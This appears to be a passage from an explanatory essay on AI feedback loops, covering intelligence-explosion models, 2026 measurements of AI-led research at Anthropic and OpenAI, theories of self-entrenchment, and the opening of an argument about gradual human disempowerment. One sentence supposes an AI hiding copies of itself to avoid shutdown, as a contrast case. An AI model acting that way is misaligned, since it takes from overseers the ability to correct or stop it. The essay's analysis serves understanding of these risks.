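S measures efficiency, so the model strictly describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But intelligence has no agreed scale, and the choice of scale affects the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of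 those odds.

### The time each cycle takes

The growth model assumes that AI can use every discovery immediately. In practice, developers have to train and test a new system before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this delay, the generation time, largely determines whether a true runaway is possible.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If improvements arrive only at the end of each year, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four, and it remains finite at every date. Capability could become infinite only through infinitely many cycles, which fit into a limited period only if their lengths shrink towards zero quickly enough.

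In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how each cycle of improvement might take less time than the last. Suppose AIs that do research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If the doubling time keeps halving, the computers' speed becomes infinite after four years.

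Real cycles are unlikely to shrink that far. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months. Some other improvements are much faster. For example, it can take an AI agent only seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work, but the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

An intelligence explosion would accelerate, then grow at a steady rate, then slow, if there is a minimum time for each cycle of AI improvement. Suppose each cycle improves AI by 20 percent. When a cycle takes a year, AI improves by 20 percent a year. When automation has shortened the cycle to a month, AI improves almost ninefold a year. If the cycle can't get any shorter, growth stays at that rate until AI approaches some other limit.

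Growth that keeps speeding up is therefore weak evidence of a runaway. Capability could grow by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and still be finite at every future date. Even without a runaway, progress could be fast enough to cause concern. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, a decade's progress would arrive every year.

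### People, experiments and data

The simple model also assumes that AI labour is the only input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several others that could run short, including human judgement, training data, and computing power for training and experiments.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. A company with a million automated researchers would have many more ideas, but no more chips to test them on. Better researchers might choose their experiments well enough to need fewer. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments, using past changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

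A bottleneck can also appear inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 days, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process twice as fast reduces the total from 100 days to 75. Making it ten times as fast reduces the total to 55, and no further speedup of that process can bring the total below 50. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the result as a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while AI works on the part it is good at, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other part.

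Some algorithms have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs. One study cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme case, an automated laboratory could discover algorithms ten times better than today's and gain nothing from them until it had ten times the computing power for training.

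AI may also improve quickly only at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. The research loop uses these abilities most, so it could accelerate while AI's ability to run a hospital or judge a legal dispute improved much more slowly. Progress could still spread to other tasks if the narrow system discovered a more general method of learning.

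### Chips, factories and revenue

Bottlenecks in computing power are less permanent if AI can also help to produce more of it. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Designs better algorithms, data and training methods | Months to train a new system | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
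| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Robots that can build every part of a factory, including more robots, can double their output by doubling their number. Ideas for better software don't multiply so reliably. Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90 percent if all three loops operate together. All the figures are rough, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

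A weak software loop therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, neither software nor chip design can accelerate progress on its own. AI then improves at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots take over chip production, after which progress gradually becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows, and the chip loops drive progress later.

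Money creates another loop, because revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this model both to a single company's revenue and to the output of the whole economy. The paper adds the strength of the research loop to the strength of the loops that run through money, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. If the research loop has a strength of 0.7 and the money loops add 0.4, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would because their total is 1.1.

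This loop is hard to measure from company revenues. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The combined rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which increased Anthropic's share of the total. Investors also fund most of these companies' spending, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For now, the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns.

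### Gradual rise, passing surge or runaway

The same loop can produce very different outcomes, depending on how strong it is and how long it stays strong. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures its strength with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. The symbol χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

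Burtsev simulates AI progress on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current methods. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. As AI improves, a larger share of its research reaches the next system, which raises R, but the remaining improvements get harder to find, which lowers R. He changes only a between runs. The peak values of R below follow from his formulas.

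| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1 and progress is gradual, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. When a is 6, progress surges past human level, but R falls below 1 about two thirds of the way along the scale, before AI becomes superintelligent. When a is 15, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, and R is still about 1.5 when it gets there. Even this runaway progress stops at the limit of current methods, although a new method could raise the limit and start another surge.

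The table is useful mainly for showing how differently the two milestones respond to changes in a. Raising a from 6 to 15 brings human-level AI forward by about four years but shortens the next stage from almost three years to less than six months. Someone who correctly predicted when AI would reach human level could therefore still be badly wrong about what happened next. The dates themselves are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts and nobody has yet measured several of the other numbers.

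In Burtsev's model, extra money and researchers speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't show that the loop amplifies itself. The length of the cycle also limits how fast the loop can amplify a gain. When R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers are at work.

The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose each of two companies has an internal R of 0.7 and also turns 40 percent of the other's gains into its own progress. If both improve by one unit, each improves by 1.1 units in the next cycle. Together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone, and an audit of a single company might miss this.

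Burtsev also considers AI that improves faster than data centres can grow. He supposes that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI and that supply grows by about 28 percent a year, so the increase would take about 18 years. His growth rate is a deliberately simple assumption, and it is low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which would shorten the time to less than four years.

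### AI's share of the research in 2026

Anthropic published one of the most direct measurements in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, reporting that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and put its share at 1 percent five months earlier.

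Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which may overstate AI's contribution. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work it leads is less important.

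OpenAI's evidence is similar. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's September report that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be taking over routine work without getting much closer to replacing researchers.

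Staff surveys suggest larger effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about four times. People judge such gains poorly, and someone who writes code four times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment to finish. The second objection also applies to Anthropic's count of merged code per engineer, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

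Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement, which many people expect AI to acquire last, by comparing their decisions with those of human researchers. Its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. The gain is modest, but research judgement is the bottleneck that more computing power would do least to remove.

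### Was the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines several of these figures into a test. It estimates that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, which implies an r of about 1. It also estimates that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

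Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI went from having no effect on productivity to quadrupling it over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to make research about ten times as productive. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

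This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of r. The authors cite a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress count. If research inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent from the staff survey. Other uncertainties make a runaway less likely. The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

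The calculation therefore can't tell us whether the loop had crossed the threshold, but it shows what researchers need to measure. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that even an accurate measurement would describe only the present. The loop's strength can change as AI improves, and near the threshold a small measurement error could reverse the forecast.

Chan and colleagues are less cautious about where the evidence points. They judge that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks hardest to automate, and radically accelerate progress. The co-authors who work at OpenAI and Anthropic have access to better evidence, but also an interest in how others interpret it.

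### METR's review of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research, interviewing staff and analysing the performance of unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

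This figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate, which allows for other sources of error, is that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

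This seems to conflict with the steady trend in the Epoch index, but Epoch and METR looked at different models. Epoch follows the best models from all developers, mostly after release, while METR also had scores for three stronger models that Anthropic had kept internal. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single step up at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend once the internal models are included.

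METR's researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they also considered a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but the researchers concluded that none could explain why it had lasted so long.

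If Anthropic's research pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made the research about 1.6 times as fast. Staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 1.6 suggests how misleading the earlier surveys may be.

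Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make the work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the details would harm the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

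METR also identified weaknesses in its measure of progress. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Human researchers still directed the work at Anthropic, and METR judged that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

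Doubling the pace of research is a large effect, but it is not yet a runaway. The research could stay at that speed, slow down as ideas get harder to find, or accelerate again as the new models are used in it. METR's researchers saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. But they say they are not confident in that conclusion, and their understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

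## What makes a process self-entrenching

The research feedback loop makes AI more capable, whereas the loops in the entrenchment account make it harder to give up. A process can spread or last without being entrenched in this sense, so the term needs an exact definition.

A process is self-entrenching if it meets three conditions:

1. Change: the process alters its environment.
2. Advantage: the altered environment favours the process over its alternatives.
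3. Persistence: the alteration remains, and keeps favouring the process, after its original cause has gone.

The original cause is whatever first made the process worthwhile or possible, such as a subsidy, a low price or a technical lead. Persistence is a matter of degree, because few changes last forever. A hospital's computer system is much more entrenched if returning to paper records would take five years rather than a week.

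### Growth, popularity, sunk cost and resistance

A process can grow without entrenching itself. Bacteria in a sealed flask multiply quickly at first, but they use up the sugar and fill the liquid with waste, which makes further growth harder. Popularity doesn't establish entrenchment either, because a count of users doesn't measure what they would lose by leaving. A restaurant can be full every night even though all its customers could easily eat elsewhere.

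A sunk cost is money that someone has already spent and can't recover. Suppose a firm paid £2 million for an AI system and closed its training school at the same time. The £2 million is gone whether or not the firm keeps the system, so it isn't a reason to keep the system. If doing without the system would mean opening a new school for £3 million, that sum is a reason to keep it, and is the only reversal cost here, because the firm hasn't spent it yet.

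Self-entrenchment also differs from deliberate resistance. An AI that hid copies of itself to avoid being shut down would be hard to remove because of its own actions. An entrenched system may be hard to remove even if it does nothing to protect itself and its supplier wants to withdraw it. The two can overlap. If a company lobbies for a law that makes its product compulsory, the law continues to favour the product after the lobbying stops.

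### Niche construction

Evolutionary biology has the most developed account of organisms that change their surroundings without meaning to. Richard Lewontin argued that organisms both adapt to the conditions they live in and help construct them, and John Odling-Smee later coined the term "niche construction". *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines it as organisms actively modifying their own and each other's evolutionary niches. A population's evolutionary niche is the sum of the selection pressures on it.

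Lewontin and Richard Levins expressed the idea as a pair of linked equations, which *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* discusses. With O for the organism and E for its environment, they have the form

rate of change of O = f(O, E)

rate of change of E = g(O, E)

O appears in the second equation because organisms affect the conditions that later select among them. If the environment changed only through causes independent of organisms, as the climate does when a volcano erupts, O would not appear there.

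Some of these changes outlast the organisms that made them, and biologists call the altered environment that descendants receive their ecological inheritance. A beaver's dam and the lake behind it can survive longer than the beavers that built them, and while they last, they affect selection on many beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. An orb-weaving spider's web also alters the spider's surroundings, but it disappears too soon for later generations to inherit.

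None of this requires a plan. Laland and colleagues describe desert snails that eat lichens growing inside rocks and, as a by-product, produce soil that supports an ecosystem. People who took up dairy farming weren't trying to alter human genes either, but the supply of milk favoured those who could digest lactose as adults. The spread of that ability may then have increased their reliance on dairy products.

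Biologists test for niche construction by asking whether an organism has significantly modified its environment and whether the modification influences selection on that organism or any other. To show that evolution followed, they also need evidence that at least one population responded to the change in selection. Self-entrenchment is narrower than niche construction, which doesn't require the organism to benefit from the change it made.

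Researchers disagree about how important niche construction is. According to Manning and Godfray's *Niche Markets* (2004), a 2003 book by Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman presents it as second only to natural selection in evolution. Laland later wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014) with four sceptics. The five agree that niche construction happens, but disagree about whether evolutionary theory needs revising because of it.

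Two of the sceptics' points also matter for AI. The definition is so broad that it includes the layer of warm air around a mammal and the chemicals its corpse releases into the soil, so being a niche constructor is little evidence of importance. The sceptics also see no reason why organisms should generally change their environments in their own favour. Parasites that compete for a host's resources, for instance, can kill the host sooner. Laland replies that niche construction will benefit the constructor on average in the short term, since organisms that ruined their own living conditions would not survive. But he accepts that its effects can build up, so an activity that helps now may do harm over several generations. Whether niche construction benefits the constructor therefore needs separate evidence in each case.

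### The Great Oxidation

Cyanobacteria are microbes that release oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis. They caused the Great Oxidation, which *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) calls the most significant chemical revolution in Earth's history. It began about 2.4 billion years ago, hundreds of millions of years after the bacteria started making oxygen.

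*Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) explains how the atmosphere could stay almost free of oxygen for so long. Where oxygen was scarce, decaying organic matter released methane, which reacted with oxygen in the air, destroying both gases. Those reactions rely on molecular fragments that form when ultraviolet light splits water vapour. Once enough oxygen had built up, some of it turned into ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. This slowed the reactions, so more oxygen accumulated and the ozone layer thickened further.

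In the model that Horne and her co-authors use, oxygen's lifetime in the air grows about a thousandfold during this transition. It starts when

P ÷ √(r − C) > 6 × 10⁸

Here P is the net productivity of life, r is the inflow of substances that use up oxygen, and C is the rate at which organic carbon accumulates in rocks, all measured in oxygen equivalents per year. Halving r − C has the same effect as raising P by 41 percent.

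How long a process has been running is a poor guide to how close it is to a threshold. In the model, the atmosphere takes more than a billion years to change if photosynthesis begins 3.5 billion years ago, but changes almost at once if photosynthesis begins less than 3 billion years ago. Horne and colleagues attribute the long delays to a shortage of phosphorus, which kept productivity just too low to change the atmosphere.

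Oxygen changed the environment in ways that both harmed and helped the cyanobacteria that produced it. *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* (Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues, 2019) describes oxygen as a significant toxicant to all life. Oxygen also interferes with the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into nutrients, which may have held cyanobacteria back, according to *Cyanobacterial Diazotrophy and Earth's Delayed Oxygenation*. But it also weathered the continents and washed more nitrogen and phosphorus into the sea, where photosynthetic life could use them. The ozone mechanism favoured the build-up of oxygen and helped the bacteria only indirectly.

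Persistence is the most doubtful part of the analogy. In 2006, Colin Goldblatt and colleagues built a model in which the same level of photosynthesis could support either a low or a high oxygen level, depending on what had happened before. Once oxygen had risen, photosynthesis could fall back below the level that triggered the rise and oxygen would stay high. This is an example of hysteresis, in which removing the cause of a change is not enough to undo it.

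Later models don't all reproduce it. *Evolution of Earth-like extrasolar planetary atmospheres* (2018) treats methane chemistry differently and finds no range in which both levels are possible. Horne's team finds a sharp transition between two stable levels, but the same conditions never support both. If they are right, a large enough fall in production would have returned the atmosphere to its earlier state by the same path.

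The geological record doesn't settle the matter. There are signs that oxygen rose briefly and fell back as early as 2.9 billion years ago, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Oxygen also fell after the Great Oxidation. *Simulations of the Evolving Ozone Layer* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 10 percent of today's level after the rise and 0.1 to 10 percent for much of the time that followed. But a sulphur-isotope pattern that forms only when oxygen is extremely scarce vanished from the rocks and never returned. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* calls this disappearance irreversible and dates the onset of the Great Oxidation slightly later, to between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago. Either hysteresis or oxygen production that stayed high enough would explain why the pattern never returned.

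The Great Oxidation is therefore good evidence that a by-product can accumulate for a very long time and then transform its surroundings through a feedback loop, but weaker evidence that such a transformation locks itself in. The transition was also "sudden" only by geological standards, since it took about 200 million years.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

Economists came to a similar idea by studying competing technologies. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, including trivial ones. W. Brian Arthur combined these two ideas in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

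In Arthur's model, half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person who adopts a technology makes it more useful to the next. Suppose a lead of ten users outweighs anyone's preference. The lead drifts back and forth until, after 100 buyers on average, one technology is ten ahead. From then on everybody chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other. Nobody can predict at the start which will win, and the winner may be the one that would have served people less well in the long run.

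Paul David had already given the most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout's greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If those results were right, offices had kept an inferior keyboard for decades.

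Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's comparison and pointed out that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on such studies. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. With further practice, they improved less than QWERTY typists who also received extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite research on finger movements that found an advantage of only about 2 to 6 percent for the Dvorak layout.

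Their criticism is strong evidence against the claim that the market chose badly. QWERTY could still be entrenched, because a layout can be entrenched without being inferior. But the criticism weakens the evidence for entrenchment, since a keyboard as good as its rivals might have survived even if switching took no money or effort. A better clue is that people in France mostly type on AZERTY keyboards, while French speakers in Quebec use a QWERTY layout. Letter frequencies can't explain the difference, because the language is the same. Each layout persists where the machines and the typists' habits already suit it.

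A process can also become entrenched without being path dependent. Arthur's model explains how small early events can decide which of two similar technologies wins. AI might instead become entrenched along every plausible path. Small early events would then have little effect on the outcome, but reversing it would be just as hard.

### A worked model of a hidden threshold

The following model is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A user gains b + 4E from AI at a cost of 10. The value of AI in unadapted surroundings is b. E measures how far the surroundings have adapted to AI, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. While people use AI, E approaches 1 with a time constant of 24 months:

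E = 1 − e^(−t/24)

where t is the number of months since use began. After 24 months, E has covered about 63 percent of the distance.

At first b is 11, so AI is worth using by a margin of 1 even before anything has adapted. Suppose b then falls permanently to 8, perhaps because the supplier cuts the quality of its service. AI is then no longer worth using without adaptation. Use continues only if 8 + 4E is at least 10, so E must already have reached 0.5, which takes 24 × ln 2 months, or about 16.6 months.

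| Month in which b falls | E | Net gain just before | Net gain just after | What users do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 1.88 | −1.12 | Stop |
| 12 | 0.39 | 2.57 | −0.43 | Stop |
| 16 | 0.49 | 2.95 | −0.05 | Stop |
| 17 | 0.51 | 3.03 | 0.03 | Continue |
| 24 | 0.63 | 3.53 | 0.53 | Continue |
| 36 | 0.78 | 4.11 | 1.11 | Continue |

Nothing visible happens at 16.6 months. The net gain rises from 2.95 to 3.03 between months 16 and 17, slightly less than it rose the month before. Someone who tracked usage or satisfaction would see a smooth curve throughout. The threshold matters only when b falls, and by then it is too late to choose which side of it to be on. (Statistical warning signs, which a later section discusses, are an attempt to do better.)

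The model also has hysteresis. New users in unadapted surroundings start only if b is at least 10, but users in fully adapted surroundings continue until b drops below 6. Between those values, people's behavior depends on their past behavior.

A temporary ban can fail to reverse entrenched AI use. Suppose b is 8, the surroundings have fully adapted, and they would lose that adaptation at the same rate if people stopped using AI. After a one-year government ban, E falls to 0.61. Using AI is still better than not using it by 0.43, so people return to it as soon as the ban ends. The ban would have to last more than 16.6 months before people could stay off AI without it. Delay also raises the tax needed to stop AI use. With b at 11, a tax of just over 1 would have stopped all use on the first day, but after four years it would have to be about 4.5.

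Real users differ, so a real threshold would be less exact than this one. Some people would leave early, and their departure might slow the adaptation that keeps others. But thresholds of this kind also occur outside this made-up example. Laland and colleagues list momentum, inertia and catastrophic responses to selection among the results of formal models of niche construction. A gradual takeoff, in which capability and use both rise smoothly, could therefore contain a point after which people would no longer go back.

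### Hard cases

Cars are almost a textbook example of self-entrenchment. They led to wide roads, distant suburbs and out-of-town shops, all of which make a car more useful. If the cheap petrol that first attracted drivers became expensive, someone who lived ten miles from work with no bus service would still drive. But these changes don't favour cars completely, because traffic slows every driver down and buses use the roads too. Entrenchment also varies from place to place. An old town with narrow streets and a good railway may be full of cars and still be able to do without them easily.

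The standard spelling of English meets all three conditions. People once pronounced the "k" in "knight", and the spelling has lasted centuries longer than that pronunciation because dictionaries, schools and printed books all support it. Few people regard this as a disaster, so entrenchment need not be harmful. It also does not make change impossible. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet within months in 1928, when only about one person in ten could read and so E, in the worked model, was still low.

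Some invasive species are self-entrenching and others are not. Cheatgrass, an annual grass from Eurasia, dries out early in the North American summer and feeds frequent fires. The fires kill the native sagebrush, and the grass grows back from seed. Removing the cattle whose grazing helped the grass spread generally doesn't bring the sagebrush back. Rats on a remote island may spread just as fast, but they deplete their food supply and don't make the island more suitable for rats. If conservationists eradicate them, seabirds often return.

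A popular app can meet the advantage condition and still disappear. MySpace was the leading social network in the mid-2000s, and every new member gave that person's friends another reason to join. By 2009 Facebook had overtaken it. MySpace had mainly changed where people's friends spent time online, and friends could move together. It had not created institutions or eroded skills in ways that would have brought anyone back.

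### Are coding agents niche constructors?

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the biological term "niche construction" to three developments of early 2026: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the open-source agent OpenClaw, and AI-assisted improvements to software for training models. An agent here is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a file system or a web browser.

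The paper argues that Claude Code reshapes the codebases it works on in ways that create new opportunities for its own later work. It certainly changes them, but it is much less clear whether the changes favour the agent. Tidier code and better notes would also help human programmers, and an agent that left the code longer and more tangled would make its own next task harder. The paper does not compare how agents and people perform on code that an agent has maintained.

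Its best evidence of an advantage may be users' habits. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Baciak and colleagues take as a sign that it came from better coordination of the agent's tools and growing user trust. If people learn to leave an agent alone for longer, that habit is part of the agent's environment and favours its further use. But better tool coordination would be a change in the agent itself, and the figure can't separate the two effects and covers only one stretch in a thousand.

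OpenClaw agents can install skills on robots, which then make new abilities available to the agents. This change plausibly brings an advantage, but it is barely entrenched if an owner can uninstall the skills in an afternoon. The paper also reports that the project had more than 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure popularity rather than how hard the skills are to remove.

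In the third example, AI agents contributed 110 optimisations in 12 hours to nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat can reproduce the language model GPT-2 in about two hours on a single eight-chip machine. The faster code remains after the agents have finished, but it helps anyone who wants to train a small model, including a person working without AI. It therefore encourages people to train more models, which matters for the research feedback loop, but not necessarily to use agents for the engineering.

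Persistence is also easy to misjudge in software. Code stays the same until someone changes it, but version control (a record of every earlier state of the files) lets a team restore last month's version with one command. Going back is easy if nobody has built on the newer code, but much harder if a year's work depends on it and the only programmers who understood the old version have left. The difficulty comes mostly from people and later work, so someone inspecting only the code would miss it.

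*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent that merely modifies code and one that evolves, which must retain something that changes how it solves later tasks. An evolving agent could improve for years and a company could still stop using it freely, provided that what the agent learned stayed inside it and the company kept its own skills and procedures.

Baciak and his co-authors are otherwise cautious. They describe the evidence as observational, accept that other theories might explain it equally well, and say that AI does not yet modify its own design in a closed loop. Their examples show modified environments but no measured effect on selection, which the standard biological test requires. The stricter test of self-entrenchment requires evidence of how quickly programmers regain their earlier pace after their team loses its agent, and whether they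 still want the agent back once they have.

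## The argument that humans lose influence gradually

Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them in one role after another. This is a much larger loss than a programming team's dependence on its AI agent, because the team's members still have votes, savings and other possible employers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this process could happen without a capability jump and without any AI system trying to seize power.

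### Five premises

Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Dependence: the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation.
2. Substitution: AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in almost every role.
3. Incentives: each firm, official or consumer gains by choosing AI, even if everyone would be better off had they all refused.
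4. Spillover: when people lose influence in one of the three systems, they become less able to correct the other two.
5. Irreversibility: people eventually have too little influence left to win it back.

If all five are true, humanity permanently loses the ability to command resources or affect what happens. In the worst case, people can't even secure food and shelter.

The argument relies most on the dependence premise. People control institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have less obvious control because institutions can't run without them. A government that lets its workers starve becomes poorer, and a general who orders a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out. No society has run without human labour, so nobody knows how much of the decent treatment people receive depends on this need.

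Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may act on existing bad incentives more effectively. A casino that makes most of its money from addicts, for example, could use AI to find more of them.

### A chain of events in each system

In the economy, the process could begin with an insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI and cuts premiums by a tenth. Its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. The handlers look for other office work, but other employers are also replacing staff with AI, so the handlers accept lower wages and spend less. Builders now earn less from households and more from AI companies. One builder, who owns a site suitable for either flats or a data centre, chooses the data centre because its buyer will pay twice as much.

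People's incomes could rise while they lose influence. Suppose annual output is 100 and households spend 80 of it. Twenty years later, output is 1,000 and households spend 120. Their spending has gone up by half, but their share of output has fallen from 80 percent to 12 percent. If AI companies have meanwhile bid up the prices of land and energy threefold, households can afford only half as much of either as before.

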